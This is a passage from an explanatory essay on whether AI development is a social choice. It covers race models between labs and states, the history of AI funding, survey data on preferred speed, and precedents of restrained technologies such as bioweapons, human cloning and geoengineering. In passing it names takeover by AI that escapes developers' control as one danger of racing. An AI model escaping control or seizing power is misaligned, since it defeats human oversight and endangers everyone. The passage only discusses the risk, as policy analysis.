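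Mutual acceleration stays stable however large *c* becomes, because the first country to accelerate causes the whole loss and the second adds nothing to it. The report lists this among its limitations. If the second country's acceleration added more than 24 to the loss in the example, that country would do better to hold back even if its rival was already accelerating.

In a version with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. When *c* is 10, each country commits to one pace, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable if a country earns at least 1.6 more per round from it than from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the country must earn at least 14 more. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI looks distant, but that is also when governments are least likely to think they need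 one.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion because it gives more weight to the harm both sides would share. It treats uncontrolled superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a danger to the developer as well as the rival, and one that can exceed the advantage of winning. In its model, a government either pauses completely or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and self-interest could lead both sides to a moratorium. People who expect a race disagree with the paper mostly about how large the shared harm would be, and reasonable estimates of that differ enormously.

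### The case for racing

The strategic case for going faster assumes that AGI would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. An authoritarian state that built AGI first might use that power to end free elections abroad as well as at home. On this view, a democracy can't rely on a treaty. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay reportedly influenced officials in Washington, wrote that being months behind "could mean being permanently left behind". *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes a passage in which he called any arms control agreement extremely unstable in a close race because breaking out of it would be too easy.

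A related argument doesn't depend on world domination. If a rival state will go ahead regardless, a country that stops still faces nearly all of the danger but gives up the benefits and its influence over how the technology gets built. This is the replaceability argument from the previous section applied to states, and it is stronger here because no world government can impose a rule that binds both sides.

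Others hope to reduce the risk by leading carefully. A developer with a clear lead can slow down for testing and stay ahead, while one that is level with a reckless competitor would fall behind. The formula *s* = Δ/*e* supports this, since the leader's safety rises with its lead. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, also find that a weaker state often won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A leader may also be better placed to do safety research, because some dangers appear only in the most capable systems, and those systems may help to find solutions. Finally, if AGI would cure diseases and make people richer, each year of delay harms the people it would have helped.

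The first model reveals a gap in the argument about careful leadership. Suppose two teams with enmity 1 know each other's strength, and the stronger one leads by 0.3. If the leader defends its lead, it wins with a safety level of 0.3. If it insists on full safety, the rival wins with a safety level just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to about 30%. Someone who cares only about avoiding a disaster should therefore want the leader to lose in this case. Staying ahead protects the public only if the leader will be more careful than a winning rival would have been, or if the rival's victory is itself a disaster.

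Many supporters of racing think a Chinese victory would be close to a disaster. If they are right, the case for racing is stronger, but this argument depends on a judgement about the Chinese government and does little to justify one American company racing another.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the case for a country to race, then dispute it on grounds of self-interest. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They first reduce the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because racing raises several largely separate dangers, including a takeover by AI that escapes control, deliberate misuse, and a preventive war by a country that fears domination. Solving the technical problem of making AI follow its developers' intentions would remove only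 the takeover danger. Racing also leaves less time for political agreements and legislation.

They then reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not dominate anyone. A small lead might not be decisive, and a rival could erase even a large one by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centre.

These changes weaken the case for racing without overturning it. In that table, a country facing a restrained rival now gets 3 whether or not it races, and a country facing a racing rival gets 1 if it races and 0 if it doesn't, so racing is never the worse choice. The case for restraint therefore depends on the further claim that a country's own choice influences its rival's. If the rival is certain to race when the country does, then with the same payoffs restraint is better if it brings the chance of the rival racing below two in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum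 warn against putting weight on the exact numbers, but the two sides should be arguing about some such threshold.

They think restraint would have this effect because racing convinces opponents that they must race too. They also recommend agreements with verification and enforcement. They are less sure about deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that tries to break away, because it could escalate to military strikes. They take no position on whether to race against an opponent who will race no matter what.

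### Races against rivals who were not racing

It matters whether a rival really is racing and whether people can tell. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence of how people react to a competitor. In the experiment, 338 participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the participant's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

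Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In further analysis, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The effect of position was weak, and its statistical significance depended on which other variables the researchers included. The experiment had no group without a competitor, so it can't show how much of the carelessness came from rivalry. A setback hurt only the participant who took the risk, whereas the models above are about harm to everyone.

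The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The fear was reasonable in 1939, since chemists in Berlin had discovered fission a few months earlier and wartime secrecy soon made German progress hard to check. But in 1942 the German authorities decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and kept only a modest research effort. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission concluded from papers captured in Strasbourg that Germany had no serious bomb programme.

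Rotblat recalled that his colleagues had reasons besides curiosity for staying when he left, including the hope of saving American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and fear for their careers. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Oppenheimer later testified that the laboratory had never worked harder at speeding up than between Germany's surrender in May 1945 and the use of the bomb.

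Work on the Manhattan Project sped up after the German rival that had justified the race disappeared. The German threat may still have been a sincere reason to start, since by 1945 the project had a huge staff, factories that were just beginning to deliver, and a war still to win in the Pacific. The case suggests that people who start a project because of a competitor should decide beforehand what they will do if the competitor turns out not to exist, because afterwards they will have other reasons to continue.

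After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence overestimated its missile program, judging that it could field hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant the United States was ahead.

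Even after better information ended the belief in a Soviet missile lead, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and around 1970 the Soviet Union overtook it in intercontinental missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal with more accurate information about Soviet plans. He also thought each side had been reacting to the other. The false belief had helped to start a missile race, although the Soviet Union had its own reasons to want more missiles, including its humiliation over Cuba in 1962.

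Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that the same could happen with AI. They argued in 2025 that states were not yet racing to AGI. Governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between laboratories and countries, and developers published many of their best models for anyone to download. They also cited a review that found no good evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. Their evidence concerns governments rather than companies, which plainly do compete, and it may soon be out of date. A Chinese company trying to catch up with an American one may also look to Washington much like a national programme.

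### Laboratories founded out of distrust

Distrust between the founders of AI companies helped to create the competition between those companies. Google bought DeepMind, then the best-known laboratory aiming at AGI, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others founded OpenAI that December as a non-profit that promised to work for everyone's benefit.

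The pattern repeated. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021, after disagreements about how the company should develop AI and how much they could trust its direction. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and become one of its fiercest critics, founded xAI in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI founder who had voted to remove Altman as chief executive, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. Money and ambition surely contributed in all these cases, and founders have reason to describe a new company as a moral necessity.

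A founder who thinks the existing laboratories are careless may be right, and a careful newcomer may develop better safety methods or hire people who would otherwise have worked somewhere worse. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, distrust increases the risk of disaster by raising enmity and adding a team. With μ = 1, two teams with enmity 0.5 choose full safety. If a third team joins and enmity rises to 1, all three choose a safety level of one third, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 67%. The founders' good intentions don't change this, because every team in the model would prefer a safe result and cuts its precautions only to avoid losing.

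The model leaves out the founders' assumption that some people will accept a lower chance of winning in order to be careful. A new laboratory that does so may take talent and customers from a more reckless one without adding to the pressure, but if it has to match its rivals' speed to attract investors, it adds to the pressure as any other competitor would. Altman's premise that somebody would build AGI anyway also became harder to dispute once OpenAI existed, because anyone considering founding a laboratory after 2015 could point to one more competitor.

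## Who decided to fund and scale AI

Altman's premise that somebody would build AGI anyway assumes that somebody would pay for it. For most of the field's history, only a few organisations could afford to, and they stopped paying more than once. This history is the strongest evidence that people chose to advance AI capability, because at each turning point an identifiable person or committee approved or refused the money and gave reasons.

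*There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that the early field depended on so few funders because its computers were large and expensive, a handful of laboratories did most of the work, and those laboratories had almost nothing to sell. In the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of that money went to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or a commitment to deliver anything specific. J.C.R. Licklider, the first director of ARPA's computing office, had taught at MIT and later returned to run an ARPA-funded project there.

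### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council was the main funder of university science in Britain. Its head, Brian Flowers, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI so that the council could decide on funding requests, according to John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Lighthill was an authority on fluid dynamics who claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) recounts that the council was worried that the field wasn't delivering what researchers had promised, and that the groups at Edinburgh and Sussex were asking for expensive American computers.

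Lighthill spent 39 working days on the review. He approved of work on factory automation and of using computers to study the brain. He rejected the research that was supposed to connect the two. He thought it was mostly an attempt to build intelligent robots, and it had achieved little.

The council said it had picked an outsider to get an unbiased view. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had given Lighthill some initial direction, but also traces the criticisms to Lighthill's lifelong belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. According to Communications of the ACM, the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Michie protested that Lighthill was unqualified and had been too hasty, but Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a leading member of the Edinburgh group, sided with Lighthill.

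The council published the report in 1973, and money for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up. The cut clearly changed what people in Britain studied, but it had much less effect on the field as a whole. Membership of the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, an American society, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Even in Britain the cut lasted only about a decade. A 1982 review for the council recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities, and the government soon launched a large computing programme of its own.

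Nobody involved in these decisions was weighing whether AI would be good for society. The council's grounds were cost and poor results, which could apply to any field of research. The US Congress came closer to a social question in 1973, when it barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. After Vietnam, its members feared that the military had too much power over university research. Congress acted on political grounds and was not deciding about AI, but the restriction made money harder to get at the elite AI laboratories.

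### Fear of Japan

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that would carry out many steps of logical reasoning at once. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project cost ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers.

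Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and co-founder of three companies, was the leading promoter of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. He told Americans that Japan was a major economic threat and would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the government invested massively in expert systems. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* calls his campaign hugely successful. Britain and Europe also started their own programmes.

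Japan may not have been competing in the way Feigenbaum described. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) maintains that the ministry was funding basic research to benefit the international community, and that industrial competitiveness was never the aim. It was written after critics had attacked the project for producing no commercial results, when "basic research" had become a more favorable description. Still, the American response seems to have depended more on what Feigenbaum and others said about Japan than on what 100 engineers were doing there.

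The largest American response was DARPA's Strategic Computing programme. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, thought he had to promise specific military uses to get a bigger computing budget. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, thought such promises foolish because nobody could predict how the technology would develop (Good Science Project, *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*). Cooper got his way, and DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) promised a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system for managing naval battles, at a cost of about $600 million over the first five years. DARPA argued that American forces needed adaptable machines to hold out against larger armies, and that the economy would also benefit.

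DARPA pitched that plan to Congress on its weapons, but most of the initial budget was for capability research that could be used for almost anything. Of the $295 million planned for the first three years, 16% was for the military applications and 54% was for the "technology base", which meant general work on areas such as vision, speech, expert systems and faster computers. DARPA published these figures, so it wasn't hiding anything from Congress, and it expected the applications to take a larger share later.

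DARPA's Strategic Computing programme eventually became a ten-year, billion-dollar initiative, according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology. DARPA gave up on the programme's autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, after disappointing results and budget cuts, and its leaders moved the money towards high-performance computing. Roland and Shiman (2002) interviewed veterans of the programme for *Strategic Computing* and found that even they disagreed about what its goals had been.

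The commercial market collapsed at about the same time. Companies had bought expert systems to replace scarce specialists, then found they had to hire other specialists to maintain the rules. By 1989, Digital Equipment Corporation, the industry's favourite success story, had 59 technical staff maintaining them.

The slump that followed in America and Britain lasted about two decades, which is good evidence that funders can slow a field but weaker evidence that they can stop one. AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Researchers who worked on neural networks carried on under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition, which can make a line of research harder for funders to recognise and end. Their work became the basis of today's systems.

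### The companies buy computers

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Almost anyone in a university could have afforded the equipment. Within months several companies were bidding to hire the three men, and Google won with an offer of $44 million.

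Google's next big decision was to design its own chip for running neural networks. Its engineers had worked out in 2013 that if people used voice search for a few minutes a day, the neural networks behind it could double the computing demands on the company's data centres. Google wanted a popular product to be affordable, and nobody involved needed a view about AGI to make that choice.

By 2019 some of the people making these decisions did have such a view. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm that year, explaining that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and Microsoft put in $1 billion. In an email later made public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Satya Nadella, its chief executive, and Bill Gates that he was very worried about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google. Nadella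 forwarded the email to the finance director to explain why he wanted the deal. OpenAI then used Microsoft's computers to train GPT-3, which led much of the field to believe that larger language models were worth paying for.

Spending is now much higher. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to a count by Tom's Hardware after the first quarter's results. Fortune reported in July that Amazon had since raised its plan to about $220 billion. The $725 billion comes to about $2 billion a day, while Strategic Computing cost roughly $2 billion to $3 billion in today's money over ten years. Not all of the new spending is for capability research, since the same data centres also run finished models and ordinary cloud services.

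Executives have been fairly open about why they invest in AI. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in 2024 that the risk of investing too little was much greater than the risk of investing too much. *Keep the Future Human* argues that companies and investors have another reason, which they prefer not to discuss in public. A business might pay a modest amount for software that makes a worker more productive, but it would pay thousands of dollars a year for software that replaces the worker. The essay can't show what directors say in private, but it points to OpenAI's published definition of AGI, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which is at least consistent with that motive.

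### What one person can do without permission

Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly in secret. He needed a salary, a desk and a library, and nobody had to approve the project. If AI research were like that, curiosity alone might sustain it, and there would be few decisions to reverse.

Someone with authority over a large budget has to approve the training of a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at the time), and can refuse. Altman has said that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. The computers used for training also need power stations, building permits and chips from very few suppliers, so many other people have to agree as well.

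As a result, academics have mostly stopped building the largest AI models. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of these models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. By 2020, about 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States were going into industry, up from about 20% in the early 2000s. Stanford's AI Index for 2025, which counts a broader set of notable models, put industry's share at nearly 90% for 2024, up from 60% in 2023. Universities still produced more of the highly cited research. Academics can therefore develop influential ideas, but they usually need a company to test them at full scale.

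This gives a small number of boards and executives a great deal of control over when a new capability first appears, but much less over how long it stays expensive. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.6 million in four years, after six halvings, even if chips got no cheaper. The estimate is uncertain, and with a halving time of 14 months, near the slow end of the paper's range, the same run would still cost about $9 million.

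A board's refusal can delay a capability, but more people can afford to build it every year. This is the pattern behind Bostrom's completion conjecture. The case for calling AI a choice is therefore strongest at the frontier, where the fewest people have to agree to stop. The cheaper methods also come from research, and the same companies pay for much of it.

### How fast people want AI to go

If these decisions were social choices, we would expect them to reflect, at least partly, what the public wants. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that wants the US to stay ahead in AI, 80% of US adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

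The wording of the question matters here because it presents safety as the reward for going slower and doesn't mention China, data-centre jobs or medical cures. People who have thought little about a subject may pick the answer that sounds more responsible. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, got a similar result in 2025 when it asked about AI that surpasses humans. In its survey, 64% of US adults thought such AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, and 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The share who wanted maximum speed was below one in ten in both surveys, despite their different sponsors and wording, which makes that finding more reliable than the exact size of either majority.

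AI researchers are much more divided. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of researchers |
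|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

The instruction about all projects removes the worry that a rival would get ahead. Even without that worry, slightly more researchers wanted to speed up (38%) than to slow down (35%). They answered in 2023, before the investment of 2025 and 2026, when the "current speed" was slower than it is now. Some who were content then may not be today, so the question is worth repeating. The Gallup question asked about trading speed against rules, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure a gap between experts and the public.

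The public overwhelmingly prefers having rules for AI to developing it as fast as possible, yet investment grew by more than three quarters in a year. Did the public's elected representatives decide that this growth was worth it?

Lawmakers have made some decisions about AI development. The California legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a milder law that requires developers to disclose their safety procedures. New York and Illinois have also passed transparency laws. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that put AI on the market, but it exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Most of this legislation governs what companies must disclose or do before release. Little of it affects whether a company may begin a larger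 training run, and hardly any of it regulates how fast AI development proceeds.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now argues for stricter regulation of his own industry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes that outside experts test the most powerful models and that the government have the power to block their release, an approach he compares to aircraft regulation. He defends the earlier, weaker laws, arguing that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed them. He also says Congress can take several years to act, and he expects AI to change beyond recognition in that time. He is right that Congress moves more slowly than the industry. Amazon, for example, revised its 2026 investment plan within the year.

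### Markets and elections as choices

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that society has been choosing through its usual institutions. Hundreds of millions of people choose to use AI chatbots, and many of them pay. Pension funds and small savers own shares in the companies that build data centres. Elected governments subsidise chip factories and approve power lines. In its 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which it said hindered innovation. Voters elected Donald Trump, and he repealed the order.

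The electoral part of this reply is stronger than critics usually admit. A party campaigned on its position, won, and carried it out, which is how democracies decide most things. The weakness is that a vote covers everything at once, so people who chose Trump because of prices or immigration also got his AI policy. The same is true of farm subsidies, and we don't usually say that nobody chose those. But in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a separate proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The vote concerned who may regulate AI, and it suggests that the election didn't settle how much freedom voters wanted to give the companies.

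The market part is weaker. Suppose a subscription is worth $100 a year more to someone than it costs, and the same person would pay $500 to have the whole industry slow down. Cancelling would lose them the $100 and have no noticeable effect on the industry, so it makes sense to keep the subscription. The purchase is evidence that the product is useful to the buyer, but not of how fast the buyer wants AI to develop. People who expect to lose their jobs to AI also can't register that through what they buy, unless they are customers willing to cancel.

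Shareholders have more say than customers in principle, but some of the largest spenders on AI are structured so that shareholders can't overrule the founder. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, though he owns a much smaller share of the company, so he can replace the directors who approve its AI budget.

Calling AI a choice blurs the difference between deliberate decisions and answerable ones. A decision is deliberate if somebody made it knowingly and could have made a different one. Flowers, Cooper, Nadella and others chose many times to advance AI capability, so its growth didn't simply happen. A decision is answerable if the people it affects can find out about it, influence it and remove whoever made it. In 2017 China's government deliberately set a national goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but Chinese citizens had no vote that could reverse it. American voters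 can remove a president or senator who supports faster development, but not the executives who decide how much to spend on the next model. So far, the voters' representatives have mostly asked those executives for information.

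## Technologies that were banned, abandoned or held back

If people choose which technologies to develop, they should have declined some valuable ones that they could have had. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, lists about ten candidates, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. She thinks worries about safety or ethics have drastically slowed all of them. In one of her examples, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

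Grace also thinks that economic incentives are weaker than people assume, even when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930, so there was demand for such a drug. Penicillin eventually arrived, which fits Bostrom's completion conjecture, but the delay counts against the stronger and more common claim that somebody will promptly build whatever is worth building.

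### What counts as a resisted temptation

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is an attempt to systematically collect cases in which somebody might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. This definition excludes a company that drops an unprofitable product, or an army that rejects a weapon because it would kill its own soldiers.

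AI Impacts has investigated three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans as plausible cases that the group has not studied.

Deliberate infection might have brought the covid vaccines forward by more than a month, saving many thousands of lives and billions or even trillions of dollars. But it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by finishing earlier, since demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. A society can give up a trillion dollars without anyone in it having been tempted by more than a small part of that. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls uncertainty about who would have gained the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong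 resistance to temptation.

The researchers found their cases by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, so the collection can't show how often restraint succeeds. Fifty successes would be a 50% success rate if there were a hundred tempting technologies, but only 5% if there were a thousand. Some of the listed successes may also be failures that nobody has discovered yet. A list compiled in 1985 might well have included the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons, when it was still secretly developing them.

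### Biological weapons

President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would renounce biological weapons. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the American programme had finally reached fruition after 25 years of work. The government destroyed the whole stockpile over the next few years and kept only defensive research.

One official reason the United States gave up biological weapons was that they were unpredictable. It also had nuclear weapons, which deterred its enemies more reliably, while biological weapons offered poorer countries a cheap way to kill on the same scale. The United States therefore gave up little and stood to gain if other countries followed. Its decision is a doubtful example of resisting a tempting technology, and Grace herself wonders whether such weapons just aren't useful.

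Britain had proposed a treaty in July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement. Its draft banned research on biological weapons and provided for on-site inspections, but the American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions (Leitenberg, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). The resulting Biological Weapons Convention banned developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring the weapons. Countries signed it in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

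At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities, some nominally civilian, which together could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise.

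They got much better evidence in October 1989, when the director of one of the main institutes defected to Britain. American and British officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close the programme, and Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, so nobody could tell whether the work had stopped. The Russian government maintains that it has no stockpile and does no illegal work, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

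American intelligence may have encouraged Soviet suspicion. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent kept telling Moscow that the United States had a secret offensive programme. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that the reports did not affect their decision. Still, without inspections the Soviet government had no good way to check whether Nixon was telling the truth.

The United States has renounced biological weapons for more than half a century, even though the Soviet Union violated the ban on them for at least twenty of those years. The United States could do this because it didn't need biological weapons to deter a biological attack.

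### Cloned and edited children

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Some infertile couples and bereaved parents wanted to have children by cloning, and a few doctors wanted to be the first to clone a person. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within weeks of the announcement, 19 European countries signed a protocol against it in January 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. Negotiations for a worldwide treaty failed because countries couldn't agree on whether to also ban cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

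Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. A company linked to a UFO religion claimed to have produced one in December 2002 but never offered proof.

Human cloning has been held back partly by technical difficulty. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they got two live infants from 79 transferred embryos. Anyone who tried this with people would have to expect many miscarriages and perhaps sick or dying babies. But cloning people remains difficult partly because scientists have refused to try it, since techniques improve with practice. AI Impacts makes the same point about nuclear power, which was getting cheaper with each doubling of capacity until regulation and public opposition slowed construction. Animal cloning has improved enough with practice that companies sell cloned pet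 dogs for about $50,000.

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 said that creating children this way would be irresponsible until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already prevent transmission by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the girls to unknown risks for little benefit. A third edited child was born the following year.

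The norm did not stop He Jiankui, who, according to Chinese investigators, forged his ethics approval. Several American scientists knew of his plans but did not raise the alarm publicly. His work came to light because a journalist found the trial's registration and because he had prepared a publicity campaign, with videos ready to post. He was easy to catch because he wanted credit for being first, whereas a private clinic that wanted only its fee would have kept quiet.

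In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting edited or cloned human embryos a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison. He left prison in 2022 and went back to gene-editing research.

Like China, most countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues reviewed the policies of 96 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited this, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. Grace considers human reproductive technology a notable case because countries have held back without formally coordinating, even though editing could make them more competitive.

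That agreement is now under some commercial pressure. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos, while three associations for cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. Public objection to gene editing depends on its purpose. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but only 19% to make the baby more intelligent. By contrast, 88% told Gallup in 2001 that cloning humans was morally wrong.

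### An experiment to dim the sun

Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere would probably cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of damage a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone might gain about $10 billion a year. The risks include damage to the ozone layer, shifts in rainfall, and very rapid warming if the spraying ever stopped suddenly.

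For decades scientists hardly discussed solar geoengineering, publishing only one or two papers on it a year. Then in 2006 Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, published an article that took it seriously. By 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year.

The Harvard professors David Keith and Frank Keutsch wanted to go beyond computer models with the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). It would have released material such as calcium carbonate from a high-altitude balloon, in amounts far too small to affect the climate, and measured how the particles behaved. In 2021 the team planned a flight from Kiruna, in the Swedish Arctic, that would only test the equipment. Environmental groups and Indigenous Saami representatives objected, partly because nobody had consulted them. Harvard's advisory committee recommended suspending the flights until the Swedish public had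 been consulted, and Keutsch's research group accepted the recommendation.

The balloon never flew. Frumkin and Peng reported in the *Harvard Crimson* that the team stopped work in August 2023 and that Harvard announced the end of the project in March 2024, ten years after its conception. ETC Group (2024), which had campaigned against the project since 2015, called the decision a victory for civil society and Indigenous peoples. Keutsch said only that it was time to focus on other research, according to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*. Shaw and Stock wrote in *An Update on SCoPEx* that Harvard's solar geoengineering research would continue.

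Nobody stood to make a fortune from SCoPEx, so this case shows that opponents can stop research driven by curiosity, which is easier than stopping research driven by profit. The refusal also sustains itself, because large countries won't use a technology that nobody has shown to be safe. AI Impacts points out that the evidence is missing because opponents block even small experiments.

The opponents succeeded only because the university was willing to listen. In 2022, while Harvard's committee was still deliberating, the start-up Make Sunsets released balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Mexico. After the launch, Mexico said it would prohibit geoengineering, and the company halted its work there.

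The restraint has weakened since then. In May 2025, Britain's research agency ARIA announced £56.8 million for 21 geoengineering projects (O'Callaghan, 2026, *'It's extremely controversial'*). Stardust, an American-Israeli company that hopes to sell reflective particles to governments, has raised $75 million (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). It planned to begin outdoor experiments in April 2026. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) describes a de facto UN moratorium on large-scale use that doesn't explicitly prohibit small commercial research. In October, more than 250 people attended a geoengineering summit in Iceland. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) attributes the change of mood to growing pessimism about stopping climate change by other means.

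### Mirror life

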